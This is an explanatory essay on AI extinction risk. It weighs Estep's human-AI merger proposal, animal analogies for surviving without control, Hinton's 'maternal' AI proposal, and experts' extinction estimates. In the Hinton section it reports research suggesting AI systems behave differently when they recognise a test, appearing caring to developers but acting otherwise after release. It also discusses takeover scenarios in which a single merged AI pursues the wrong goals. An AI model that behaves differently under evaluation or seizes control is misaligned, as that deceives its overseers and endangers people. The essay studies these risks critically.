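Estep proposes that humans merge with AI. He says the merger has begun, because language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and already reflect human values and concepts. People who continued the merger might share in the machines' abilities. He thinks this could give humans some protection from both extinction and irrelevance, and he wants at least as much investment in merger research as in more conventional safety work.

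He also suggests that the major AI systems should merge. Rival systems have reasons to keep acquiring resources in case another overtakes them. A single global system would have no rival, so it might stop expanding before it threatened people.

But a machine can preserve human ideas without preserving humans. Italian descends from Latin, but this did not keep the Roman Empire alive. Similarly, training a language model on human writing does not make it depend on living people. A merged being might also be mostly machine, and Estep himself says it need not resemble a biological human. Human populations could therefore die out even if the merger succeeded.

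Merging all the AI systems would also leave no independent system of similar ability to oppose the merged one if it had the wrong goals, and those goals could become permanent. Estep acknowledges that nobody knows whether the merged system would be indifferent or hostile to human welfare.

### How animals survive under human dominance

The argument's fifth premise is that losing control endangers human survival. Gorillas, cattle and rats survive for different reasons, though none of them controls what people do.

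Mountain gorillas survive largely because people choose to protect them. About 250 lived in the Virunga mountains of central Africa in the early 1980s, and a census in 2015 and 2016 found 604. *Extreme Conservation Leads to Recovery of the Virunga Mountain Gorillas* (2011) found that groups used to people, which had daily guards and veterinary care, grew by about 4 percent a year, while groups not used to people shrank slightly. Tourism helps pay for the protection, so the gorillas benefit from the money they bring in as well as from people's affection for them.

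People could survive in this way if machines valued them, but the protection could end if the machines lost interest, and it might cover only a small population. Western gorillas have been less fortunate. They are far more numerous, but hunting, disease and forest loss have reduced their numbers.

Kulveit and colleagues compare people in an economy run by machines to cattle on an industrial farm, which neither understand nor influence the systems that feed them. Cattle survive because they are useful to people. The world has about 1.5 billion of them, while the last known aurochs, their wild ancestor, died in Poland in 1627. Domestication saved the lineage but gave people control over its breeding, movement and slaughter.

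The comparison with cattle may be too optimistic about survival. Farmers keep cattle for meat and milk, which machines don't need. Machines might need human labour for a time, but the number of horses in America fell quickly once machines could do their work more cheaply. Usefulness would protect people only while they could do something that machines couldn't do better or more cheaply.

Rats survive although most people would like to be rid of them. They eat human food and waste, hide in buildings and breed fast. People can eliminate them where they try hard enough. The Canadian province of Alberta has kept itself almost free of rats since the 1950s, and a long campaign removed them from the island of South Georgia. In most cities, though, killing every rat would cost far more than it is worth.

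Humans are also widespread and adaptable, so small groups might survive in places that machines didn't use. But machines would leave behind heat and scrap metal rather than food. People also breed much more slowly than rats. If something killed nine-tenths of a population, rats that double their numbers every two months would recover in about seven months, while people increasing by 2 percent a year would need about 116 years.

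These examples show that survival without control is possible. The fifth premise is therefore false if it means that losing control must lead to extinction, but it remains plausible as a claim about risk. Of the three ways to survive, deliberate protection seems the most likely to work for people because they wouldn't have to be useful or hard to eliminate, though the machines would have to care about them.

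### Hinton's proposal

Hinton wants developers to make machines care for people as a mother cares for her baby. He says a baby controlling its mother is the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother* reports that he thinks machines should care more about people than about themselves. He expects the caring machines to protect people from rogue ones, and calls the proposal "the best I can do here, so far".

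In October 2026 he repeated the comparison at the Starmus festival in Tenerife. According to IBTimes UK, he argued that the commitment should endure even if machines can change their own programming. He had said at an earlier conference, the Greek site Madata reports, that most caring machines wouldn't want to remove the instinct because they wouldn't want people to die. Instrumental convergence would then help people, since a machine that protects its goals would protect a good one too.

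The main criticism is that nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system put human safety first. Hinton admits that the technical method is unclear, and IBTimes UK notes that researchers have no reliable one. Testing would also be difficult. The same article reports that Hinton cited research suggesting that AI systems may behave differently when they recognise a test. A machine might therefore appear caring to its developers and act otherwise after release.

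The comparison with mothers has limits too. Evolution shaped maternal care over millions of years, and a mother usually shares half her child's genes, yet some mothers still neglect or harm their children. A good mother also overrules her baby and expects it to become independent, whereas people might depend on machines forever. If Hinton's proposal worked, it would protect human survival but not human dominance.

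Others doubt his premise that superintelligence is inevitable. BetaKit cites Tim Dettmers of the Allen Institute, who argues that physical constraints may slow the growth of computing before it can support such a system. If Dettmers is right, developers may have much longer to find a way to make machines care about people, or may never need one.

### How likely is extinction?

Hinton has estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity within about 30 years. When an audience member asked about this at a Toronto conference in 2026, he said he "optimistically" believed the chance was below 15 percent.

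Typical estimates in surveys are lower. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports one of the largest, a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, to debate the risks and give estimates.

| Who | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
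| Hinton | AI wipes out humanity | About 30 years | 10–20%, or "optimistically" below 15% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment | No limit | 5% (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, because people can't control AI | No limit | 10% (median) |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction | By 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% (median) |

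The two figures from the 2023 survey are inconsistent. The second is higher than the first, even though losing control of AI is only one way in which it could cause a catastrophe. Different researchers answered the two questions, and the wording probably affected their answers. Both questions also combine extinction with disempowerment, which people could survive.

These figures are judgements about a chain of events, because there are no past cases to count. Modest disagreements about each step produce large differences in the final estimate. Suppose someone gives a 50 percent chance that machines will come to know much more than people, a 10 percent chance that they will then take control, and a 10 percent chance that this will cause extinction. Multiplied together, these give a 0.5 percent chance of extinction. Someone who chooses 90, 50 and 50 percent gets 22.5 percent, 45 times as high.

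Familiarity with the arguments varies too. Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do experts disagree on existential risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, and that the least worried tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. This could mean that the arguments persuade people, or that people who already worry are more likely to read them.

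Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said that Hinton's estimate was "not grounded on science". According to Constantin, Hinton replied that he wasn't predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10 percent chance of crashing. Huang is right that the estimate isn't based on statistics, as an estimate of bus crashes could be. But an estimate close to zero has no such basis either, and Hinton's argument for caution would still apply if the true chance were well below 10 percent.
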